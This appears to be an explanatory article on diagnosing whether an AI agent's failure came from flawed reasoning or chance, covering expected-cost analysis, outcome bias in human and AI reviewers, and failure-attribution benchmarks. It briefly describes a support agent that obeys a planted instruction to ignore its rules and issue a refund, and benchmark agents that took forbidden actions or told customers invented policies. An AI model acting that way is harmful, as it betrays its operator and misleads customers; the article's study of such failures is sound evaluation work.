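# Diagnosing whether an agent's failure came from its reasoning or from chance

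## Flawed decisions, bad luck and the terms needed to tell them apart

Diagnosing an agent's failure means finding out whether the agent decided badly or decided well and had bad luck. An agent here is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and responds to the results. Decision analysts, courts and accident investigators have long had to judge choices whose results the chooser only partly controlled, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The distinction matters because a bad decision calls for a change to the agent, while bad luck may call for a sturdier environment or no change at all.

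In a hypothetical example, an agent has to move a company's database to a new server. It can first check that the backup is complete and will restore, or it can skip the check. The agent skips it in 80% of its runs. The company loses data in 30% of the runs where the agent skips the check and 10% of the runs where it doesn't. These rates stay the same when an engineer forces the choice, so the difference comes from the check itself and not from some hidden difference between the migrations. In the run under audit, the agent skipped the check and the company lost data.

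An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task, from start to final result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy may be random, as it is here, where the agent sometimes skips the check and sometimes runs it in the same situation. The investigator of the lost database knows a good deal about the policy, but that does not automatically explain why this one episode failed. Skipping the check raises the failure rate from one in ten to three in ten, so most migrations that skip it still succeed and some that include it fail.

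### Was the decision faulty, and did the fault matter?

The question "Was it the agent's fault?" combines two questions. The first is whether the decision was faulty, given what the agent could know at the time. The second is whether that fault changed the result.

*Introduction to Decision Analysis* (Parnell and Bresnick, 2013) gives a standard definition of a good decision as one that is logically consistent with the decision-maker's preferences over the possible outcomes, the alternatives available and an assessment of the uncertainties. The definition does not include the eventual result. In the migration example, the percentages alone are not enough to judge the decision to skip the check, because it also matters what could be lost and how long the check takes. If the database holds test data that anyone can rebuild in a minute, and the check takes a day, skipping it may well be right.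 If the database holds the only copy of the customer records and the check takes two minutes, skipping it is hard to defend, and just as hard in the 70% of cases where nothing goes wrong. People find this difficult to keep in mind once they know the outcome, a tendency that *What Makes a Good Decision?* (National Academies, 2026) calls outcome bias.

The second question is best known from the law of negligence. A teaching resource from Oxford University Press gives the "but for" test: but for the defendant's breach of duty, would the damage still have occurred? If so, the breach is generally not a factual cause. The test presupposes a finding of breach, so a court can find that a defendant breached a duty and still conclude that the breach did not cause the damage.

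Accident investigators also distinguish factors that contributed to an accident from other factors that increased its risk. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology* defines a "contributing factor" as an event or condition without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, where "probably" means a likelihood of about 66% or more. Any other factor that raised the risk is an "other factor that increased risk", whether it probably had no influence on the accident or the evidence could not settle its influence. Skipping a backup check could fall under either heading, and which one it falls under doesn't affect how good or bad a practice it was.

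Reading the record of a failed run does little to answer the second question, because faults are also common in runs that succeed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) cites MAST, a catalogue of fourteen failure types developed from 150 transcripts, in which verification failures appeared "frequently even in successful runs". The skipped check in the migration example could be a cause of the failure or something that merely occurred alongside it, and the paper argues that nobody can make that distinction from a finished transcript alone.

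Wright and Puppe (2016) point out in *Causation* that the but-for test works only where no second cause was sufficient by itself. Suppose the agent skips the check on a corrupt backup and, in the same hour, an operator deletes that backup by mistake. Either error would have been enough to lose the data, so the test wrongly rules out both as causes. Such cases are a minority, but an investigator who finds that the failure would have happened anyway should ask what else would have caused it.

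### Four routes to the same bad result

Crossing the two questions gives four situations, all of which can look alike in a log of failures.

The simplest case is a failure caused by a faulty decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and sends the money. If it had decided against the refund, it would not have sent the money.

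An agent can also be at fault without its fault causing the failure. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, decided in 1968, a night watchman with arsenic poisoning went to a hospital, which sent him home without adequate treatment. He died, and his widow sued. The court accepted that the hospital had failed in its duty but rejected her claim because he would have died even if the hospital had admitted him. Similarly, if a fire had destroyed both the server and the backup an hour into the move, the migration agent would still have been at fault, but its fault would not have caused the loss.

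A sound decision can also cause a loss. A poker player bets on a hand that has a 51% chance of winning, and loses. Folding would have saved the money, so the bet caused the loss in every ordinary sense, but it was still the right bet. This is the clearest kind of bad luck, and it is where a but-for test used alone is most misleading, because a "yes" can be mistaken for evidence that the decision was flawed.

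Finally, a decision may be sound and have no effect on the outcome. If an agent checks its backup, finds it good, starts a migration and then loses everything in a fire, skipping the check would not have saved the data.

Correcting a fault in the decision would have prevented the harm only in the refund case. The hospital's practice still needed correcting, because treatment might save the next patient.

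All four situations begin from a bad result, but an investigator who looks only at bad results will miss many faulty decisions that led to good ones. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined the successes of three language models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under written rules. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as taking a forbidden action or telling the customer about an invented policy. The exact figures deserve some caution because GPT-5 did the scoring and was also one of the three models tested, though the researchers also examined 131 cases by hand.

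### Habit, sampling noise and environment chance

A bad result can have three sources. The first is a habit of the policy, an error that the agent usually makes in a given situation. The second is sampling noise, randomness inside the agent that can make it choose differently on identical input. A language model draws each successive piece of text from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge. A slip is an error that the policy rarely makes in a given situation but made this time because of an unlucky draw. The third source is environment chance, randomness in the world after the agent has acted, such as whether the disk fails, the network drops, or the unchecked backup happens to be good.

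In principle, repeated runs can separate habit, sampling noise and environment chance. If an agent receives exactly the same input many times and makes the same wrong choice nearly every time, that choice is a habit. If the choice varies, the variation is sampling noise. When the choice is then held fixed over many runs, any variation left in the result is environment chance. All three contributed to the lost database. The agent skips the check four times in five, which makes skipping a habit. In this episode it sampled that more likely choice, and a loss with a 30% chance of happening then occurred.

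Real measurements seldom separate flawed decisions from bad luck cleanly. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents operate business software, reports that one model's scores on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across independent runs. The software started each run in an identical state, so the paper concludes that the environment cannot explain the spread. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, which the paper reads as a fixed way of failing. Both readings are plausible but uncertain, because three matching scores are few and software that starts in an identical state may still behave differently afterwards. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists sources of variation in the environment, including response times, rate limits and unstable replies from outside services, as well as in the system that runs the test, including its retries and timeouts.

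Results vary widely between runs of the same agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, repeating every configuration ten times. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on more than a third of the tasks. Runs still differed when the model's temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choices. Differences in rounding and in how the servers batch requests made the runs diverge, often within the first few percent of the text.

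"Chance" is therefore ambiguous here. To the company that lost its data, an unlucky draw inside the agent and an unlucky disk look much the same, because in both cases the system usually works and this time it failed. For a diagnosis, they are nearly opposites. Environment chance acts after the decision, so it is not evidence against it, while sampling noise produces the decision itself. Suppose a different migration agent skips the check once in fifty runs. That rate is a property of the agent, and its builders can change it, so a skipped check is not bad luck of the kind the poker player had. Saying that a failure "was just randomness" is incomplete without specifying whether the randomness was in the agent or in its environment.

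### The basis of a decision and the action it produces

So far "the decision" has meant the choice to skip, but an agent can take a sound action for faulty reasons. Ronald Howard, who coined the term "decision analysis" in 1964, held that every decision should have a clear basis, which SDG's *The Clarity Test* presents as a three-legged stool: what we want, what we can do and what we know. An agent's decision basis is its aims, the options it considered and the information it used, together with the inference that connected them.

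The same action can come from different reasoning. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) analyses a crash in which a self-driving car without the right of way enters an intersection because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The self-driving car might be a reasonable car that trusted the signal, a reckless car that ignored the risk, or a malicious car designed to provoke collisions whenever it can do so without an obvious traffic offence. Two hypothetical changes to the situation distinguish them. A different turn signal could have made only the reasonable car stay put. If the self-driving car had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, only the malicious car would have waited, as if to lure the other car across its path. The reckless car would have entered the intersection in both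 cases. The researchers could test such hypotheticals because they had the code for the car's decision program, and they tried the method in simulated traffic.

Flawed reasoning can also lead to the same action as sound reasoning. Suppose the migration agent skipped the check because it misread a log entry about another database as proof that this backup had passed a test. It also overlooked a note in its instructions from an administrator who had tested the right backup that morning. An agent that reasoned well would have relied on the note and skipped the check too. But the backup had become unusable since the morning, and the data were lost. Skipping the check caused the loss, since a check would have exposed the problem, but the misreading did not, because the agent would have skipped the check even if it had reasoned well.

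A flaw in reasoning caused a failure only if it changed the action and that change affected the result. Tort lawyers have a similar rule, which Wright and Puppe call a fundamental requirement. The wrongful aspect of the conduct must have caused the injury, not just the conduct as a whole. In a standard illustration, a man hands a loaded revolver to a child, who drops it on a friend's bare foot. Handing over the gun was wrongful because the gun was loaded, but the bullets had nothing to do with the crushed foot.

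The action itself may be hard to find. Shah notes that the step that carries out the harm is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. In the refund case, the call that sends the money only executes a choice made one step earlier. The action may also be an omission, as in the migration case, where the log contains the command that starts the transfer but no entry for the check the agent left out.

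### Interventions, counterfactuals and what data can settle

Both links are claims about what would have happened otherwise, and such claims come in two kinds. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the effects follow. This is written do(x), so do(check) means forcing the agent to check. Over many migrations, do(check) leads to data loss in 10% and do(skip) in 30%. A counterfactual concerns one episode that has already happened, such as whether the data in a particular migration, on that day and with that backup, would have survived if the agent had checked.

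Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, call the first kind of inquiry "effects of causes" and the second "causes of effects", and use a small example to show why perfect knowledge of the first does not yield the second. A trial establishes that a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, but the trial can't establish whether the medicine is the reason, because its results would be the same in two different cases. The medicine might help two children in three and harm the rest, in which case every healthy child who took it, including Ann, is healthy because of it. Or it might help one child in three and do nothing for the others, in which case half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, and the chance that it helped Ann is one in two.

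A structural causal model makes the difference between the two kinds of claim exact. It consists of equations that fix each variable from its causes and a random input. For the migration, two are enough:

choice = skip if A is below 0.8, otherwise check

result = g(choice, E)

Here A is the agent's internal draw, a random number between 0 and 1, and E is everything in the world that bears on the result apart from the choice, such as the state of the backup and the health of the disks. The function g gives the result for each combination of choice and E. Computing an intervention means replacing the first equation with "choice = check" and drawing E afresh, as though for a new migration. Computing the counterfactual means making the same replacement but keeping E as it was in the audited episode. But nobody observed all of E, and nobody knows g for the choice the agent did not make.

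A quantity is identifiable if perfect data of a given kind would determine it. The 30% and the 10% are identifiable from forced runs, because an engineer with enough runs could estimate both as precisely as she liked. The probability that skipping the check was necessary for this loss, known as the probability of necessity, is not identifiable from those runs, for the reason Ann's case illustrates. The two rates could arise if checking only ever helps, or if it rescues some migrations and ruins others, say because a test restore occasionally overwrites live tables. Forced runs can therefore only narrow the probability of necessity to a range.

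A value function gives the expected final result from a situation if the agent follows a stated policy from there. If a migration that keeps its data counts as 1 and one that loses data counts as 0, the value is 0.7 after the agent skips the check and 0.9 after it completes one. These values are expectations from before the outcome is known, so losing the database later does not change the 0.7. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value over the policy's own choices.

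## Judging the decision without regard to its result

The first step in diagnosing a failure is to judge the decision by what the agent knew, or could easily have learned, at the time. The investigator lists the options the agent had and compares their expected losses, ignoring what actually happened. An option's expected loss is the resources it uses plus the loss from each possible result multiplied by that result's probability.

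### Expected costs at the moment of choice

In the migration example, let a data loss cost the company $100,000 and the backup check cost $1,000 in staff time and delay. At the known loss rates of 30% without the check and 10% with it, the expected costs are:

skip: 0.30 × $100,000 = $30,000

check: $1,000 + 0.10 × $100,000 = $11,000

Skipping was the worse choice by $19,000, and it would have been worse by the same amount if the data had survived. The check is worth running if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average, which is (0.30 − 0.10) × $100,000 = $20,000. If the check meant closing an online shop for a day at a cost of $25,000, skipping would be reasonable, because its expected cost would be $30,000 against $35,000 for checking, and a loss after skipping would be bad luck.

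This comparison should use the probabilities that the agent's information supported, which may differ from the rates an engineer measures afterwards. A rough estimate is often enough. The $1,000 check pays for itself if it lowers the risk of loss by more than one percentage point, so the investigator only has to decide whether the agent had reason to expect a reduction that large. It usually did, but skipping the check would have been reasonable if the agent had a reliable note that an administrator had just tested the backup.

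Gathering information is also an option, though it takes time and resources. An agent that doesn't know whether a database holds customer records or test data can often find out with a single query. When $100,000 may be at stake, failing to run that query is a fault in itself. The list of options should also include any the agent never mentioned, such as making a fresh backup, asking the administrator or postponing the move.

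A one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 has the same expected cost in dollars as a certain loss of $10,000. If losing $100,000 would bankrupt a company, it should not treat the two as equivalent, so decision theorists replace money with utility, a measure of how much each result matters to the decision-maker. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) explicitly adopts expected utility as a standard for judging choices, without arguing that it is the only correct one.

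Helzner's model measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. At one extreme the agent picks at random, and at the other it always picks the best option. An agent anywhere in that range chooses the better of two options at least half the time. The migration agent performs the check, which is the better option by the investigator's estimates, in only 20% of its runs, so inattention to expected cost can't explain its behaviour. It must be acting on different probabilities or values from the investigator's, or following some other rule. Its choices alone are unlikely to show which, because in Helzner's simulations choices under uncertainty gave a precise estimate of the agent's sensitivity to expected utility but only a vague one of its beliefs and values.

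### How each element of a decision can fail

*What's a Good Decision?*, a handout for managers from ELITE Leadership Institute, lists information, alternatives, values and logic as the four parts of a decision basis. An AI agent can go wrong in any of them.

An agent's information is faulty when the agent overlooks, misreads or invents a fact. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In one kind of fault, the agent looks up the refund policy for a nonexistent product code, and in another it fetches the customer's order a second time instead of the policy. In both cases, it then decides on the refund without having read the policy.

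An agent's alternatives are inadequate when they leave out the right option. A support agent that considers only paying or refusing a claim, when it could also pass the case to a person, may choose well between two poor options. This flaw is hard to spot in a log, which records what the agent did and perhaps what it considered, but not the options it missed.

An agent can misjudge how much an outcome matters and still get the rest of its reasoning right. If the migration agent's instructions stress the deadline and never mention the data, it might treat a data loss as costing only $2,000. Skipping the check then has an expected cost of $600, compared with $1,200 for checking, so the agent skips it, which fits its understanding of the task. In that case, the instructions may need fixing.

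An agent makes an error of logic when it has the right facts, options and aims but draws the wrong conclusion from them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes a problem for language models about a test that detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. If only 1% of cases are true, a case that tests positive has about an 8% chance of being true. An agent would make an error of logic if it used such a test on its backups, took one alarm as near-certain proof of corruption and deleted a healthy copy.

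The National Academies guide adds that a good decision leaves room to change course when new information arrives. When an agent works through dozens of steps, the investigator may therefore have to judge more than one decision. The agent may have had good reason to start the migration but not to continue after a disk warning.

### Outcome bias in human reviewers

An investigator usually learns of the failure before examining the decision. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) provides the classic evidence that this order distorts judgement. In its first experiment, 20 students read 15 short medical cases and rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Baron and Hershey reminded them in the instructions to rate "the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it".

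In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

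Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of 140 pairs and the failed version higher in 9.3%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count, and seven answered no. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four who believed they had ignored the results.

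Four further experiments addressed possible objections. Students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the text revealed, so Baron and Hershey tested gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 received a rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when the man declined it. A man who chose the certain $200 received 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

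Another experiment excluded ratings from anyone who thought results should count, and the bias remained. The bias also affected predictions of the physician's future competence, even though a separate hospital team had performed the operation.

In the last experiment, the decision-maker who lost had chosen better than the one who won. Each of 111 students read about a partner who drew two cards on behalf of them both, and each red card won $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. When the partner began with the mystery deck and drew black, switching to the ordinary deck was sensible, because the black card was evidence against the mystery deck. After a red card, switching made less sense. The partner always switched. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and one became less willing,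 while after two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The surgery result has held up in much larger samples. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes or repeat an earlier answer. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average ratings for a similar case were 1.66 after a good outcome and 0.88 after a bad one. In a later wave, they were 1.64 and 1.04.

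Unlike the original students, most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought that the result should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. These people were following their own standard when they rated successes higher, and clearer instructions might change their ratings. But the 44 participants who thought the result should not count also rated successes higher, at 1.71 against 0.96, so agreeing with the right standard does not prevent the effect. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% death rate in the surgery case because it made the decision look difficult, so the effect may be smaller where one option is plainly better.

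### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, which distorts people's estimates of how likely the result was. Baron and Hershey credit Baruch Fischhoff with demonstrating hindsight bias in 1975, when he described events to people and asked them how probable various outcomes were. People who knew the outcome rated it as more probable than people who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities in their own cases so that they could separate the result's direct effect on judgments of the decision from hindsight bias.

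Both biases can affect the same review. In the version of the migration where the check costs $25,000, skipping it is reasonable. A reviewer with hindsight bias sees the ruined database and decides that the risk of skipping must have been obviously high, perhaps 80%. At 80%, skipping has an expected cost of $80,000 against $35,000 for checking, so a sound decision looks like a serious mistake. Measured loss rates would correct that estimate, but they would not help a reviewer with outcome bias, who accepts the 30% and the arithmetic and still marks the decision down because the data are gone.

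### When the result is legitimate evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be relevant to judging a decision. If the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, a bad result can be evidence about what those things were. They consider it reasonable for a judge who knows only that the result was bad to suspect a bad decision.

The migration example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose the log is incomplete and the investigator can't tell whether the agent ran the check. Before learning the result, she knows only that the agent skips it in 80% of runs. The agent skips the check and loses data in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of all runs, and runs the check but still loses data in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. A loss therefore raises the probability that the agent skipped the check from 80% to 24/26, or about 92%. If the data had survived, the probability would have fallen to about 76%. But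 if she can see in the log that the agent skipped the check, the probability is already 100% and the loss doesn't change it.

A reviewer can ignore the result when the log contains everything that bore on the choice. This is more realistic for a language-model agent than for a physician, because engineers can store the exact text the model received at each step, including instructions, retrieved documents and tool outputs. The log has to preserve this text after any shortening, because a reviewer who reads a full configuration file when the agent received only its first page will misjudge what information the agent had. No log records what the model learned in training. If the model learned from thousands of accounts of similar migrations, it may have had grounds for confidence that the reviewer lacks, and the result then provides some weak evidence about whether those grounds were good.

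A result can also improve the estimate of risk for the next decision. The first loss from a new type of backup may justify a higher estimate from then on, but it does not make the earlier estimate unreasonable.

### Outcome and hindsight bias in AI reviewers

Developers increasingly use language models to review agents' transcripts. So far, little research has tested whether these reviewers mark down a sound decision because bad luck led to a bad result. No one appears to have run a direct equivalent of Baron and Hershey's experiment on AI judges of agents, stating every probability and varying only the result.

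*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. Agents wrote software tests meant to expose a known bug, and a language model judge scored the quality of their work on five fixed dimensions in 1,255 transcripts. The researchers used later runs, which the judge never saw, to determine which tests worked. When the judge had no information about results, a randomly chosen successful transcript outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 72.8% of the time. The figure rose to 83.1% when the researchers told the judge the result of the new test's first run on the faulty code. Showing it the correct repair of the bug made no clear difference.

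The score from the judge who knew the result is a better forecast, but it is contaminated as a rating of the agent's work, because the work was the same in both conditions and only the judge's knowledge of the result had changed. This does not prove outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense. Here the result was real evidence of quality, since a test that does not run cannot be a good one, whereas in their surgery case the patient's death carried no information about the decision.

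Researchers have tested hindsight bias in language models more directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) covers 30 biases, including this one, and treats it as a sign of hindsight bias when a model's estimate shifts towards the true value after the model has seen that value. In Jhang's design, models estimate the probability of everyday events before and after learning the outcome, with and without an instruction to set the outcome aside. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgements of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome. All of this work concerns probability estimates, not verdicts on decisions.

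Some researchers have given language models the surgery case, but had them imitate particular survey respondents. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the correlation between the models' answers and those of the people they imitated was between −0.02 and 0.08. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that such imitations tend to behave more rationally than the people they imitate. Neither finding reveals much about a model reviewing a real failure, where the case is unfamiliar and the transcript is long.

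*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests AI judges for biases including "fallacy oversight", in which a judge looks at whether the final answer is correct and ignores errors in the reasoning that led to it. A judge with this bias would approve an agent's reckless migration if it happened to succeed.

### Hiding the result, mixing in successes and fixing the criteria

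The most direct remedy is to hide the result from the reviewer. Asking the reviewer to disregard it works much less well, as Baron and Hershey found with students, and there is similar evidence for AI judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how scores from an earlier evaluation influence a model's own scoring. The researchers tried remedies on one combination of model and task, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

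*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating AI judges, shows one way to hide the result. The judge assesses one step at a time. It receives the agent's output and the information the agent had at that step, but nothing from later steps and none of its own earlier verdicts. This is close to Baron and Hershey's recommendation that human reviewers re-analyse a decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time.

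Hiding the result is harder when the reviewer reads a summary written after the event. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict the outcomes of British employment tribunal cases from published judgments. The models outscored legal experts who had the same summaries, but part of the models' success came from a small set of retrospective phrases that gave the outcome away. An incident report that mentions "the unverified backup" also gives the outcome away. Reviewers should get the original log, cut off just before the action in question. The choice of where to cut can also be a clue, because the person cutting knows what went wrong. To avoid this, every migration log can be cut at the command that starts the transfer, whether or not the company lost data.

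That requires logs from successful runs, which are useful for another reason. A reviewer who sees only failures can appear perceptive by finding fault with everything. Mohammadi tested a small language model that flagged 99% of the faulty runs, which looks excellent until one learns that it also flagged all 100 of the correct ones. A larger model that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 33% of the correct runs. Without successes in the pile, neither habit would have come to light. (How selecting only failed episodes distorts estimates of an agent's habits is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

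Reviewers can also fix their criteria beforehand. For the migration, before anyone opens the file, they would write down the cost of a loss, the cost of the check, the probabilities that the agent's information supported and the resulting threshold of $20,000. What reviewers are asked to check affects what they find. Mohammadi gave one model the full record of each run and varied only its instructions. On faults that left the final reply unchanged, the model flagged every faulty run and no correct ones when told to check each step. When it was asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. Fixed criteria don't replace hiding the result, though, because Yan and colleagues' judge used the same scoring guide throughout and its scores still changed when it knew the result.

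Reminding reviewers of the basis for a decision may help them judge it fairly when they already know the result. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, who reduced outcome bias by making the decision-makers' intentions more prominent before people judged them. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the research consultancy the Behavioural Insights Team, reports an experiment with a similar result. Participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by a route that makes 11% of drivers late, when the alternative makes 15% late. Among those without AI advice, the share who would take the worse route next time was 32 percentage points higher if the passenger had missed the flight than if the trip had gone well. Among those who saw advice from a language model, the gap was 10 points. But 94% of the first group finished the survey and only 70% of the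 second, so dropouts may explain some of the difference.

An engineering team that replaces a sound policy after one unlucky run makes the same mistake as the drivers who switched. It can guard against this by having reviewers record their verdict before they learn the result. The reviewers can then reopen the verdict only if the result exposes a gap in the log, such as a missing disk warning that the agent had received.

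## What a transcript reveals about the agent's reasoning

An agent may make dozens of decisions in one episode, so an investigator has to find the relevant one before judging it. The most common method is to read the transcript, which records what the agent received, wrote and did at each step, and identify the step where things went wrong. An engineer or another language model can do this.

### The decisive error

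Researchers call this step the decisive error, and *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition. An agent's action is a decisive error if replacing it with a feasible correct one, leaving the earlier steps unchanged and letting the episode continue, leads to success. The earliest such step counts as the root cause.

In the migration example, the obvious candidate for the decisive error is the command that starts the transfer without checking first. To call it decisive, the investigator has to know that the data would have survived if the agent had checked. The known loss rates don't establish that for a single episode.

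The definition therefore describes an experiment that a reader of the transcript doesn't run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* cites AgentLocate, a system whose designers adopt this definition but state that their judge "does not execute" the counterfactual. The judge reasons about the log instead.

The definition also leaves open what counts as a correct action. Almost any failed episode would have succeeded with a good enough first action. If the migration agent had begun by asking the administrator to test the backup, the data might have survived, so its first step would count as the decisive error. Readers avoid this conclusion by looking for a step that a competent agent would not have taken, but competent people disagree about which steps those are.

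*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree about which steps cause a failure. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently marked every step that they thought had led to failure in 289 transcripts. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames a different step from an analyst who is happy for them to start by writing code.

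According to In and colleagues, a failure often has several valid explanations and no single step that is its true cause. The figures only partly support this conclusion. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which lowers agreement, and people disagree even about questions that have a right answer. Running the corrected episodes might have shown that some of the experts were wrong.

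### How often language models name the right step

The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed transcripts in which human experts labelled the decisive step. Of these, 126 have at most ten turns and come from a system that assembles a new team of agents for each task. The other 58 average 52 turns and come from a fixed team called Magentic-One. When the benchmark appeared, the best method identified the right step about 14% of the time, roughly the same as guessing on the short transcripts.

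Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 name the right step in about half of the short transcripts and a third of the long ones. Naming the right agent is easier, and Opus 5 did so in 82% of the long transcripts.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to pick out the decisive step from the hidden states of smaller models. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for each piece of text it reads. When Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, was prompted to name the decisive step, it was right in at most 14% of short transcripts, while a probe of its hidden states was right in 48%. The researchers conclude that the model's hidden states contain information about the decisive step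 that its answers leave out. But the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had seen none, so the comparison is uneven. A probe also reached 37% on a model with only half a billion parameters, which suggests that part of the signal is simpler than a finished diagnosis.

Other methods use hidden states in different ways. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, identify the dominant patterns in the hidden states from failed transcripts without step labels. They needed labels only to tune the method's settings. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so a step that fits those patterns poorly is suspect. Jin and colleagues trained a larger classifier on 1,496 failures and 1,044 successes.

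The table shows how often each approach names the labelled step.

| Approach | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (Jin and colleagues) | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole transcript at once (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 15% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step (Jin and colleagues) | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 51% | 36% |
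| Hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 48% | 34% |
| Hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B (Jin and colleagues) | 45% | 33% |

Small differences between these scores mean little, because the three teams tested on different portions of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long transcripts are also consistent with a test set of only 28, in which 36% would be ten correct answers. The scores measure agreement with human readers, who did not run the experiment in the definition either. Jin and colleagues' training labels came from three language models that read the transcripts. All the valid answers matched in only 766 of the 1,496 failures, and people had to settle 384 of the rest.

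*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by creating failures with a known cause. Its designers take a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, insert an error there and let the run continue. They keep the altered run only if it fails. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks. On the text portion, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna identified the step with the inserted error 33% of the time when it read the whole transcript at once and 64% when it went through the transcript step by step. Their own classifier reached 91%.

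That 91% does not measure how well the classifier would diagnose a real failure. It had trained on 5,006 failures made in the same way, and it may have learned to recognise inserted text. The runs are also short, averaging six steps, and a random guess is right 26% of the time. Chance can corrupt even these labels if each altered run continues only once. Suppose an engineer inserts a harmless spelling mistake into a migration that included the check. The company still loses data in 10% of runs with the check, and the spelling mistake would then be labelled the cause.

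Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no labels at all. They compare how probable an action is under a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and under an earlier version of the same model. For an ideally trained model, they prove that

advantage = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a constant that sets how strongly training held the model to its earlier behaviour. An action that training made less likely is therefore suspect. However, this advantage is relative to whatever the training rewarded. If training rewarded fast migrations, it would have made skipping the check more likely, and the score would count the skip in the agent's favour. The method is better suited to catching slips than habits that training itself produced.

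### Why the worst-looking step is often the wrong one

An agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out, as in Shah's refund case. Because each step builds on the ones before it, one mistake may also lead to failed commands, contradictions and repeated attempts to recover, all of which look worse than the original mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, and its later steps are failed attempts to return to the task. In the long Who&When transcripts, the decisive step comes at about turn 15 of 52 on average, so most of the text comes after it.

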